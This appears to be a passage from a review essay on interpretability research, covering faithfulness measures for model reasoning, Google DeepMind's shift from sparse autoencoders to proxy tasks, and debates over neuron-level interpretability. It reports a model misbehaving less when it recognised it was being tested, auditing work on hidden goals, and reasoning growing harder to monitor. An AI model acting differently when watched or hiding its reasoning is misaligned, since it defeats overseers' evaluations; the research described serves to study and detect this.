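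Checking the tests against an independent standard would help. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted how two models would rank, using labels of what the models stated in their reasoning. All of the paper's measures found a significant difference between the models, but one measure of whether the answer needed the reasoning ranked them in the wrong order. This was a weak check even for the measures that passed, because a worthless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

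New measures keep appearing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) lists several recent ones and adds its own, which scores whether each reasoning step is necessary and whether it is sufficient. It also cites a study of 12 open models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, but such percentages mean little without knowing which test produced them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that unfaithful final answers tend to be uncertain, but this association weakens for steps further from the answer and can even reverse. This work is much closer to fragmentation than the research on SAEs, where several tests at least agree in direction.

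### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority. They write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs but learned little from reducing reconstruction error, because nobody could say how small the error had to be or what reducing it further would achieve.

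Researchers learned more from specific tasks. For instance, classifiers built on SAE features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data, though researchers had expected them to. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge. They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but once researchers knew what they were looking for, building a dataset for it usually worked better.

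The team now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, which gives measurable feedback on a larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering.

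Nanda and colleagues admit that a proxy can mislead. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, although they doubt this happened. In another task, researchers had to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The training data they were given included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could account for much of their success. Buçinca and colleagues found the same risks in proxy tasks for users.

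Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, people will need ways to inspect their internal activity directly.

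### Did a shared test end the popularity of SAEs?

Google DeepMind's decision is strong evidence against lock-in. Several of the researchers behind it had helped create Gemma Scope, the free collection of SAEs that AxBench tested. They had more invested in the method than almost anyone, but they reduced their work on it about two years after it became popular. Users of SHAP did not react this way to the attack by Slack and colleagues, but that attack requires a dishonest developer, which many of them had no reason to fear.

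The decision is harder to credit to a shared benchmark, because Nanda and colleagues explain it mainly through particular tasks, not a ranking. But they thank Christopher Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, among the people who influenced their thinking, so that benchmark may have played some part. A large laboratory can also change direction more easily than thousands of separate users, because a few people decide and no regulator or customer expects a particular method.

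Not everyone abandoned SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) still described them as a valuable tool. Nanda and colleagues argued only that SAEs were not useful enough to justify so much investment. The method lost priority on tasks where it did badly but kept a role in open-ended discovery, roughly as one would hope if researchers were responding to evidence.

The turn to practical tasks has not produced a common test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Part of the evaluation was whether the method helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and it did. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that their improved way of reading concepts from a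 model's layers beat two earlier versions in their own evaluations. Both results may be sound, but an engineer cannot use them to choose between the two methods.

One reader of the Google DeepMind post quoted Kuhn's view that a paradigm wins by solving problems that practitioners recognise as acute, and thought proxy tasks could supply such problems. Practitioners would have to agree on those problems, but so far each team mostly chooses its own.

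### The case for studying models before there is a use

Other readers worried about what the new approach would discourage. One argued that researchers can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its likely effects within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that practical tasks make interpretability compete with methods that never look inside a model. Prompting can do better on these tasks without teaching anyone anything, so the work that explains the most may not survive.

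Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and suggest checking every few weeks whether an idea leads to a prediction that an experiment can test. They note that Lindsey's team finds such tests useful for confirming an insight but less useful for finding one. The two sides therefore differ mainly on when to apply a test. A researcher who understands something about a model should eventually be able to predict what it will do, even if the prediction has no practical value.

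Recent work on neurons shows why this kind of research can matter. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in one modern language model have one main job. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. If he is right, researchers built SAEs to untangle something that was already mostly readable, which a contest between SAEs and prompting would not have revealed.

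The evidence for interpreting language models through individual neurons is promising but unsettled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a companion piece, they found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Cammarata concedes that his own percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

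Another dispute concerns how many neurons a model needs at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied their test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token. Larger models are therefore sparser when measured by share, but harder to read, because anyone tracing a single prediction has to deal with more neurons.
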